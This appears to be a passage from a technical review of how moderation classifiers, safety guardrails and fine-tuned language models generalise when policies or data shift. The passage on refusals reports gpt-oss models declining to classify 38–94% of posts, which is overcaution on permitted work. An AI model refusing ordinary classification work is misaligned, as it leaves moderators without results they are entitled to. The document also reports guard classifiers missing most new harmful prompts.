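The correct label for the first example differs between the two sites, which is concept shift, so a classifier that considers only the post will be wrong on one of them. An encoder fine-tuned on the shopping site's decisions would need new labels from the esports chat, while a model that can apply a policy in its prompt needs only the chat's policy. A site can also convey its policy through typical posts, as Majumdar and colleagues did for Bluesky. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes keeping decided cases in a library outside the model, so that moderators can change the policy by editing the library.

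Putting the rule in the prompt makes its wording a new source of error. In one case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model used a written policy to judge whether another AI system had behaved safely when it paraphrased public health information. The model answered "safe" in all three runs. When the testers replaced words in the policy with synonyms, without changing what it allowed, the model's answer changed to "unsafe".

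### Four sets of rules for the same posts

Dong and colleagues tested more than 20 models on 2,000 posts under each of their four sets of rules. Three closed models, Grok-3 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, had the highest average scores. The table gives average F1 for six other models, first with the rules alone and then with two worked examples added.

| Model | Access | Rules only | With two examples |
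|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | closed | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | open-weight | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open-weight | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | open-weight | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The best closed and open-weight models in this group score almost the same, and all six make many mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GPT-4o supplied the first round of labels for the test, and people decided only where all three disagreed, so the scores of Claude and DeepSeek may be too high.

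Dong and colleagues conclude that models fall back on their safety training when a rule permits something that sounds offensive. GPT-4.1, their main example, had a precision of 0.72 under the shopping rules and 0.51 under the esports rules. Part of that drop occurs because precision falls when there are fewer violations to find, as it did for the phishing detector. General insults, which only the shopping rules ban, occur in 591 of the posts, while the most common offence under the esports rules occurs in 176.

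Refusals are clearer evidence that safety training can interfere with classification. Under three of the four sets of rules, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave no usable answer for 38% to 46% of posts, and gpt-oss-20b gave none for about 94%. Dong and colleagues left both models out of the rankings, which makes the open-weight models look more dependable than they were.

### The same image under different policies

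*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, which is built from 62 pairs of images. Each pair has an unsafe picture and a copy edited to remove the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows everything in the set. The strictest, L5, bans even a couple embracing and classes 59% of the images as unsafe. The table gives accuracy for L1 and F1 for the rest, in per cent.

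| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |

Qwen scored an F1 of 37 under L3 and 70 under L5, which does not fit Piao and colleagues' claim that models do well under the conventional policies, L3 and L4, and badly under the extreme ones. F1 rises with the share of unsafe images, and flagging every image would score 74 under L5. GLM scored about that under L5, and it labelled no images safe under the policy that allows everything. Llama Guard labelled nearly everything safe under most policies. Both models seem to have applied their own standards and ignored the policy text.

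Fine-tuning Qwen on one policy did not teach it to apply others. After training under L1, where every label is "safe", it labelled every image safe under all five policies. Training under L5 raised its F1 under that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered its accuracy under L1 from 47% to 41%. The researchers' method, which adds reinforcement learning on edited images, averaged 49.4 across the five policies, barely above the untuned model's 48.7. They did not report scores for general-purpose closed models.

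*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of model on a larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench. Its 2,000 items combine 265 images with different sets of policies, averaging seven or eight sets per image. The Policy Shift Score is the percentage of item pairs with the same image but opposite correct answers for which the model gets both answers right. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

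| Model | Access | Accuracy, policies like those used to train PolicyShiftGuard | Accuracy, held-out policies | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | tuned by the researchers | 86.3% | 69.9% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 70.1% | 78.3% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 66.6% | 68.9% | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | open-weight | 66.2% | 58.0% | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 61.1% | 53.5% | 18.8 |
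| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | open-weight | 65.8% | 54.7% | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open-weight | 54.5% | 50.7% | 4.8 |

Two closed models are well ahead of the untuned open-weight ones, but Claude is level with Qwen3.5. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the Policy Shift Score rises from 4.8 at 7 billion parameters to 27.4 at 72 billion. Several models scored below random guessing because they mostly gave an image the same answer whatever the policy.

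Song and colleagues made PolicyShiftGuard by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on matched pairs. Each pair shows one image under a policy that blocks it, q⁺, and under one that permits it, q⁻. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training adds

penalty = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the gap that training demands. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.4 and 2.0, the penalty is 0.6. The image is identical in both, so the model can reduce this penalty only by using the policy. Without it, average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. *SingGuard* (2026) uses a similar method, editing the rules and then recomputing the correct label for the same content.

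Whether the tuned model is more accurate than Gemini depends on how familiar the policies are. It was 16 points more accurate on policies like those it was trained on and 8 points less accurate on held-out ones. Even on the held-out policies, it was better at changing its answer when the policy changed, with a Policy Shift Score of 70.4 compared with Gemini's 55.9.

### Small models built to read policies

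A developer can also turn any policy into a series of yes-or-no questions. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, trained a 3-billion-parameter open-weight model this way, on about 54 million examples. The input contains a question, such as "Does this text describe any form of deliberate physical harm?", and the content to check. The model's score comes from its raw outputs z for the two answers:

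score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Many of the training examples pair a harmful text with two questions, one about a harm the text contains and one about a related harm it doesn't. The correct answer to a question about physical violence may be "no" even though the text describes a kidnapping, so the model cannot succeed by detecting harm in general.

Across standard text-safety tests, Shieldstral averaged 84.9% F1, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model almost seven times its size. On a test with a separately designed set of categories, Shieldstral scored 91.3% and the OpenAI model 94.1%. Much of Shieldstral's performance comes from its training data. On a validation set of the same kind, a version trained only on public datasets scored 61.1%, and adding 4.4 million generated examples raised that to 84.4%. The researchers compared Shieldstral with other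 safety classifiers, not with general-purpose closed models.

Shieldstral's F1 on random Bluesky posts was only 0.13, mainly because so few of them were unsafe. With the same error rates, its F1 would be nearly 0.9 on the validation set, where the correct answer is "yes" for about 62% of items.

OpenAI compared its open-weight policy models with the closed GPT-5. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, each model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if every label is right. The 120-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% and the 20-billion-parameter model 43.6%. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that GPT-5 scored 43.2%. As with consistency on contrast sets, requiring every answer to be right gives even a fairly accurate model a low score. According to TechInformed,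 OpenAI also cautions that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks.

The order reverses on *SafePyramid* (2026), whose policies include exceptions, conditions and unfamiliar frameworks. The closed GPT-5.5 had the best average score, 54.2%, and the open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 23.6%. When the testers gave gpt-oss-safeguard-120b one rule at a time, its score rose to 52.4%. It could apply many of the rules separately but not combine them. Shieldstral answers one question at a time, so its results can't show whether it can combine rules.

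## What happens when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow or easy set of examples

A company that needs a classifier for one job usually fine-tunes a model on a few thousand labelled examples of that job, whereas instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks at once. The company's examples often come from one source and are often the easiest to label. Fine-tuning on them usually raises accuracy on new inputs of the same kind, but it can make a strong model less accurate on other inputs.

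One cause of poor generalisation, also seen with HANS, is that examples from a single source share shortcuts and training rewards a model for using them. Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining, even when the examples contain no such shortcuts.

### How fine-tuning distorts useful features

The last layer of a classifier, its head, turns the features computed by earlier layers into a label. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning changes every layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on pretrained image models, using ten pairs of original and shifted data. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on the original data and 59% on the shifted data, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing.

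A small invented example shows how this can happen without any shortcut. Suppose x₁ measures praise in the words people use about films, x₂ measures praise in the words they use about kitchen goods, and the correct sentiment score for a review is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The model computes

score = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ belong to the pretrained features and v is the head. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is right except for scale, and v starts at 1. All the training examples are film reviews, so x₂ is always zero.

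Linear probing can change only v. It raises v to 2, which fits the film reviews and also gives the correct score for kitchen reviews. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 2, with each at about 1.41. x₂ is zero in every training example, so b₂ has no effect on the training error and never changes. The fully fine-tuned model scores film reviews perfectly, but it gives kitchen praise a weight of 1.41 instead of 2.

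Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for networks with two linear layers. They also show that stopping training early does not help. In the example, the weight on kitchen praise equals v, which rises from 1 to 1.41 and never reaches 2.

Their remedy is to train the head first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when the second stage began, so there would be no error left to correct and the features would not change. In the experiments, this two-stage method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy was also about 1 point higher on the original data and 10 points higher on the shifted data. However, ordinary fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift when the two datasets were very similar or the pretrained features were poor.

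### Two closed models fine-tuned on one dataset

Closed models can lose accuracy in the same way. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned closed models this way on 10,000 examples from SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. They compared the fine-tuned models with the same models prompted with a few examples, using challenging inference datasets such as ANLI and WANLI and standard ones such as MNLI.

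| Model | SNLI | Challenging shifted tests | Standard shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

The paper reports that accuracy on the challenging tests fell by 5.13% for GPT-4o-mini and 10.95% for Gemini. These figures are percentage points, equal to about 8% and 14% of each model's starting accuracy.

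Fine-tuning made the two models more alike. Gemini was 12 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini on the challenging tests before fine-tuning and 6 points ahead afterwards. On the standard tests, GPT-4o-mini started ahead, but it got worse and Gemini improved. On each group of tests, the model that started ahead lost more, evidently because its original way of judging the pairs suited those tests better than what it learned from SNLI.

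### How much of the loss better data recovered

Customers who fine-tune a closed model can choose the training examples, but they cannot change how the model trains. Stacey and colleagues kept the training set at 10,000 examples and replaced up to 500 for each label.

The best way to choose from existing data was to add examples on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was least certain. This raised its accuracy on the challenging tests by 1.45 points, a little over a quarter of the accuracy lost through fine-tuning. The gain was statistically significant with 20 training runs but not with five. Joining three hypotheses about the same premise into one longer hypothesis raised accuracy by 1.15 points. In these items, a single false part makes the whole hypothesis a contradiction, so the model has to check every part.

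Adding examples that the model had got wrong did not help. Many of these "hard" examples were mislabelled. When the researchers read 50 of them, they disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 24% of the uncertain examples and 4% of ordinary SNLI items.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini and Gemini write new examples for their own fine-tuning. Short, simple examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the standard tests to 83.3%, recovering all of the loss there, but slightly lowered it on the challenging tests. Longer premises, with hypotheses that depended on several parts of them, raised accuracy on the challenging tests by 2.82 points for Gemini, again about a quarter of the loss, and by 1.25 points for GPT-4o-mini. A third model, Command R, lost about as much after training on the examples that GPT-4o-mini had written.

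### The same test for encoders

Stacey and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders on all of SNLI, about 550,000 examples. The table lists the WANLI score separately, but the average for the challenging tests includes it.

| Model | Training examples | SNLI | Challenging tests | WANLI | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 550,000 | 92.6% | 42.6% | 56.3% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 550,000 | 93.1% | 48.4% | 61.6% | 79.5% |
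| Command R | 10,000 | 91.1% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,000 | 92.5% | 59.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10,000 | 92.6% | 65.9% | 62.6% | 81.4% |

All five models do about equally well on SNLI, but the larger language models score 11 to 17 points higher than the better encoder on the challenging tests. Fine-tuning therefore made the closed models somewhat less robust, but they remained more robust than the encoders. The researchers conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for robustness research.

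The size of the larger models' lead depends heavily on the test. DeBERTa-large matches them on WANLI and matches GPT-4o-mini on the standard tests. The lead comes from a test of cause and effect, a set of hypotheses that the premise only implies, and ANLI. ANLI may exaggerate it because its annotators were trying to fool the encoders of the time, but the other two tests show a gap too. The encoders also trained on 55 times as many SNLI examples, so the comparison varies both the model and the amount of narrow training. Stacey and colleagues note that the larger models had far more pretraining and may have seen some of the test data.

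### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal size

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023), Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that most studies suggesting prompting is inherently more robust than fine-tuning had compared models of very different sizes. A typical comparison set a prompted GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, against a fine-tuned RoBERTa with about 350 million. The 2023 comparison by Yu and colleagues had a similar mismatch.

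To remove it, they used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. Each model received 16 labelled examples of natural language inference, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The shifted test was the part of HANS that exposes the word-overlap shortcut.

On HANS, fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 to 12 points at 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but the two were within about 2 points of each other at 30 billion. Prompting can look better when the models compared differ in size. In the same results, with examples from RTE, a small inference dataset, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points.

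Neither fine-tuning nor prompting was reliable. Results varied widely with the choice of examples, and on paraphrase detection most models did no better than always giving the most common answer. Most of the prompted models also scored close to that level on HANS, which made prompting easy to beat in this comparison. Fine-tuning on more examples, up to 128, improved the larger models on HANS but not the smallest ones.

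Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found a similar benefit with larger training sets. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one task and tested it on other datasets for the same task. On paraphrase detection and inference, the fine-tuned model consistently beat the original on these other datasets. On sentiment, where the original was already good, the two models performed about equally well. Fine-tuning on summarisation or question writing made the model worse at the same task on new data. They suggest that classification transfers more easily because the list of labels is fixed, so the model can apply what it knows without working out what form the answer should take.

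These studies are consistent with the losses in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini if the effect of fine-tuning depends on how good the model already is. A base model that can barely do inference from a prompt has little ability to lose, and it learns the task even from narrow examples. A model that already does the task well on varied inputs can shift towards patterns specific to one dataset. No single study tested this directly, and the studies also differed in the number of training examples, from 16 to 10,000. If this explanation is right, narrow fine-tuning is riskiest for the strongest models.

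### Safety classifiers on new prompts

Companies use safety classifiers to decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports a November 2025 test of ten open-weight classifiers. Of the 1,445 prompts in the test, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. The paper gives separate scores on the public and new prompts for nine of the classifiers, and all nine were 6.5 to 57.2 points less accurate on the new ones.

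About 62% of the public prompts and 93% of the new ones are harmful, so a classifier that rarely flags anything will be less accurate on the new prompts even if it recognises harm equally well in both groups. To correct for this, the last two columns of the table give the share of harmful prompts that each classifier caught. These shares are calculated from the published totals, and the ranges allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts.

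| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

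Llama Guard caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both groups, so its 26-point loss comes almost entirely from the different proportions of harmful prompts in each group. The losses of the three best classifiers reflect a real drop in performance on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten harmful prompts from the public collections but about a third of the new ones.

Training on the public prompts, or on many like them, could explain these losses. But the new prompts were also meant to be harder to recognise, and 145 prompts written by one author may not represent what real users send. The paper's results give little support to its suggestion that a classifier whose accuracy stays steady when its instructions are reworded may also generalise better. Qwen3Guard varied by only 1 point across seven sets of instructions and still lost the most on new prompts.

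Some smaller classifiers had higher overall accuracy than larger ones from the same family. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% and the 8-billion-parameter version 48.4%, while ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. The smaller Llama Guard scored higher mostly because it flagged more prompts of every kind, including 36% of harmless ones, compared with 3% for the larger version. This raised its accuracy because 65% of the test prompts are harmful. Flagging every prompt would have been more accurate than seven of the ten classifiers. The smaller ShieldGemma caught more harmful prompts than the larger one with few extra false alarms, but its accuracy varied by 21 points depending on the instructions, far more than the 7.7-point gap between the two sizes.

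### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can also do very well on data like their training data and badly on other data. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four benchmarks. On three of them, it matched or beat the detector designed for that benchmark. On the fourth, a large mixed collection called MAGE, it came close to the best existing detector.

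The researchers then tested each fine-tuned detector on the other benchmarks. A detector gives each text a probability of being machine-written and flags those above a threshold the user picks. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each detector caught when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
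|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

The detector trained on academic writing transferred well to peer reviews, catching 83% of the machine-written ones, but the detector trained on peer reviews caught only 34% of machine-written academic text. Peer reviews seem to be easy for any of these detectors, so a good result on them is weak evidence that a detector generalises.

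Shen and colleagues also trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten kinds of text and tested them on the tenth. The detectors gave 60.4% of 5,000 human texts from the unseen kinds at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Almost all their predictions were within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, but only 69% of those confident predictions were correct.

The AUROC, a common summary score, does not show this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and it averaged 0.93 on the unseen kinds. If a human text scores 0.97 and a machine-written one 0.99, the order is right but the detector still flags both. A higher threshold would help, but the user would need human texts of the new kind to set it. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the detectors caught 59% of machine-written ones.

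Training on several benchmarks together did not close the gap on a benchmark left out of training. Adapting to a few examples of the new kind of text helped more. The researchers trained a detector to adapt quickly, gave it ten human-written and ten machine-written texts of that kind, and combined its predictions with those of the original detector. This raised the share of machine-written texts caught from 59% to 69%.

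### Training on easy examples

A training set can also be narrow because its examples are all easy. Developers often have many correctly labelled easy examples and few hard ones, because experts take longer to label hard examples and make more mistakes on them. Researchers disagree about whether training on easy examples is enough for a model to do well on hard ones, though the published results conflict less than descriptions of them suggest. Most of these experiments use questions with a single correct answer, many of them multiple-choice.

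Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions, tested them on hard ones, and measured

recovery = (Easy − Untrained) / (Hard − Untrained)

Recovery is the gain in accuracy on hard test questions from training on easy examples, divided by the gain from training on hard examples. Both gains are measured from the model's accuracy with no training examples. For instance, if a model scores 50% with no training examples, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, the recovery is 8/10, or 80%.

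"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" (Hase et al., 2024) used four sets of questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge, and ranked difficulty by school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and other measures. With about ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama 2 70B achieved between 70% and 100% of the improvement on hard questions that it got from hard examples, on every human measure of difficulty. Linear probing and fine-tuning on 160 examples gave similar results on most of the datasets. Hase et al. think the easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, whatever the difficulty of the question.

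Recovery was lower when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On university science questions, it was 74% after training on questions for 13- to 14-year-olds and 57% after training on questions for 8- to 9-year-olds. But easy data can be the better choice when hard data is labelled less accurately. On hard university and school science questions, if hard examples were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, training on easy examples gave better results once 10% of the easy labels were wrong.

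In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found only a modest loss from training models on easy problems alone, although they cite earlier studies for the view that such models often fail on hard ones. They trained models on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on all five. The largest loss was for a 34-billion-parameter model, which scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on every level. Hard problems make up about 55% of the test, so if they accounted for the whole gap, the loss on them would be about 6 points.

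The same model scored 20.6% without fine-tuning, when its prompt included examples of every level. Easy training improved on that score by 11.6 points, which is 78% of the 14.8 points gained from full training. This share falls within the range that Hase and colleagues report, although the measures differ slightly because the test here includes easy problems.

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge whether each step of a solution, and its final answer, was correct, again using only easy problems. They then had the first model write many solutions to each test problem and chose the answer by a vote that gave more weight to solutions the classifier rated highly. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote, especially on the hard problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger model reached 52.5% accuracy. Judging steps may transfer to hard problems better than solving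 does, because the solution to a hard problem can consist of many steps that are each no harder than those in an easy one.

### Ten bands of difficulty

In both studies, people decided what counted as easy for most of the measures. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead graded questions by how models had answered them. They collected the published answers of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and used the item response model to estimate each question's difficulty.

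The human and model rankings agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the strongest agreement was 0.56, between model difficulty and answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but at −0.08 in MATH. In the multi-subject test MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models. A set of questions that teachers consider easy can therefore include many that are hard for models.

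Kordi and colleagues divided each benchmark into ten equal bands, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on one band at a time. They then measured how much fine-tuning changed each model's accuracy on each of the other nine bands.

Gains were largest in the difficulty bands closest to the training band and shrank with distance, sometimes becoming losses. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 2.5 14B trained on the easiest band improved on other easy questions but not on the harder half. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bands made the model worse on easy questions. Training on any band made almost no difference on ARC's science questions. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed some transfer between distant bands, while the Llama models mostly showed none. Larger models were more accurate overall,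 but their gains also shrank with distance.

These results seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues think earlier work overestimated transfer because it used human ratings of difficulty and only two or three difficulty levels. That could explain much of the disagreement. If the examples people choose as "easy" vary widely in difficulty for models, training on them is less narrow than it looks. However, Hase and colleagues also used a difficulty measure based on models' errors and found similar recovery.

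The two studies also measure success differently. Kordi and colleagues test whether training on easy questions is better than no training. They never test a model on the difficulty band it trained on, so they can't say how much training on equally hard questions would have helped. When a model already answers well without fine-tuning, as instruction-tuned models often do, easy and hard training may both add very little, so recovery could be high even though the gain is close to zero.

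Some bands were also small, with about 130 questions each for GSM8K and about 75 each for MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories. The hardest bands probably also contain more errors in the answer key, because strong models that answer such a question correctly are marked wrong, which makes the question look hard. Stacey and colleagues found many wrong labels among the examples their model got wrong, and similar errors could explain some of the damage from training on the hardest questions.

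The practical advice from all three studies for building a classifier is compatible. A few easy examples can be enough to get a capable model to use what it already knows, but they are a poor substitute for hard examples when the model needs to learn something new. A fine-tuned model that scores well on hard items may also no longer get the easy ones right.

### Labels from a weaker model

When people cannot label hard examples reliably, a developer may have to train a strong model on labels that are partly wrong. Researchers simulate this by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. This is the reverse of distillation, and researchers hope the student will do better than its teacher.

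A strong student model can learn well from a weak teacher's labels when the teacher's mistakes are random. If a weak sentiment classifier mislabels a random fifth of reviews, no simple pattern fits its mistakes, so the student is likely to learn the correct rule. If the classifier always mislabels sarcastic reviews, the student can learn that mistake as if it were part of the task. A teacher may make more of these consistent mistakes on shifted data.

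In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a weak model (the teacher) labels unfamiliar data to train a stronger one (the student). They trained AlexNet, an old image network, on ordinary ImageNet pictures and had it label pictures with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The student was less accurate than its teacher on 11 of the 19 kinds.

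Results were better for text. Small language models learned to rate Amazon reviews written by one group of people, then labelled reviews written by others. The share recovered is the student's gain over its teacher, divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels.

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student | Student with correct labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% |
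| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 14B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 75.7% | 50% |

When the reviews came from the same source as the teacher's training data, the share recovered was 31% for the Llama pair and 53% for the pair with Qwen2.5 7B. Shift therefore reduced the benefit but did not remove it. The true reduction may be larger, because the students had more training examples in the shifted experiments.

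Jeon and colleagues recovered more of the possible gain by using three weak teachers that differed only in their random starting points. The student first learns from examples on which all three agree. It then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it continues training. In the image experiments, it usually gave the most weight to the teacher that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct labels for that data. On the shifted reviews, the method raised the Llama student to 71.1% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student to 70.2%, recovering 75% and 86% of the possible gain. On medical exam questions, where the teacher scored only 25.7%, the student scored at most 2 points higher, even with 70 billion parameters.

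## Reinforcement learning and written reasoning

In the supervised fine-tuning described so far, the developer supplies an answer for each training input and the model learns to copy it. Doing this on narrow data can make a strong model worse on other inputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training rewards the successful ones. Developers use this method to train models that write out their reasoning before answering, so studies have to separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the reasoning.

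### Copying answers and rewarding attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every word of the reference answer, including words that don't affect whether the answer is correct. If the model would solve a puzzle by multiplying first and the reference solution adds first, training pushes the model towards adding first, even if both approaches work.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. Each answer then gets an advantage:

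advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Questions the model gets right about half the time therefore have the most influence. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this kind of implicit filtering, which favours medium-difficulty examples, explains why reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning in models that handle images and text.

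Reinforcement learning may also change a model less than training it to copy reference answers, because it works with answers the model already gives. If an answer already appears a fifth of the time, making it more common takes a small adjustment. A reference answer in an unfamiliar style may have had almost no chance of appearing, so copying it means changing many word choices at once. Some versions of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point.

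Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, cite two earlier studies in which reinforcement learning kept models closer to where they started. In their own tests, holding a supervised model close to its starting point improved on ordinary supervised training, but it helped less with new instructions than varying the training prompts did, and it sometimes reduced accuracy on harder problems. Staying close is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

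### The experiments behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through real city streets. It learns to give its moves as compass directions and is then tested with terms such as "left" and "right". In both tasks, the prompt always states the current rule.

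The researchers also changed the model's visual inputs, switching from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. Both training methods started from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone some supervised fine-tuning. In the comparison of rules, both methods also used the same amount of computation.

| Shifted test | Starting checkpoint | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
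|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new terms (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new terms (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while further supervised training lowered them all. But the gains under new card values were only 3 to 3.5 points, and they depended on retries. After each wrong answer, a checking program gave feedback and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on text cards with new values by 5.99 points with up to ten checks, but by only 0.48 points with one. A classifier in use normally gets one attempt and no feedback, so the 0.48-point gain is more relevant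 to it.

Reinforcement learning also needed supervised training first. Without it, the base model wrote long, unfocused answers and every run on the card game failed. After too much supervised training, reinforcement learning could not stop the model from using the old card values.

### A model that ignores an instruction that never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues reproduced the supervised failures and examined what the models had learned. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompts renamed them, for instance as 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell to zero.

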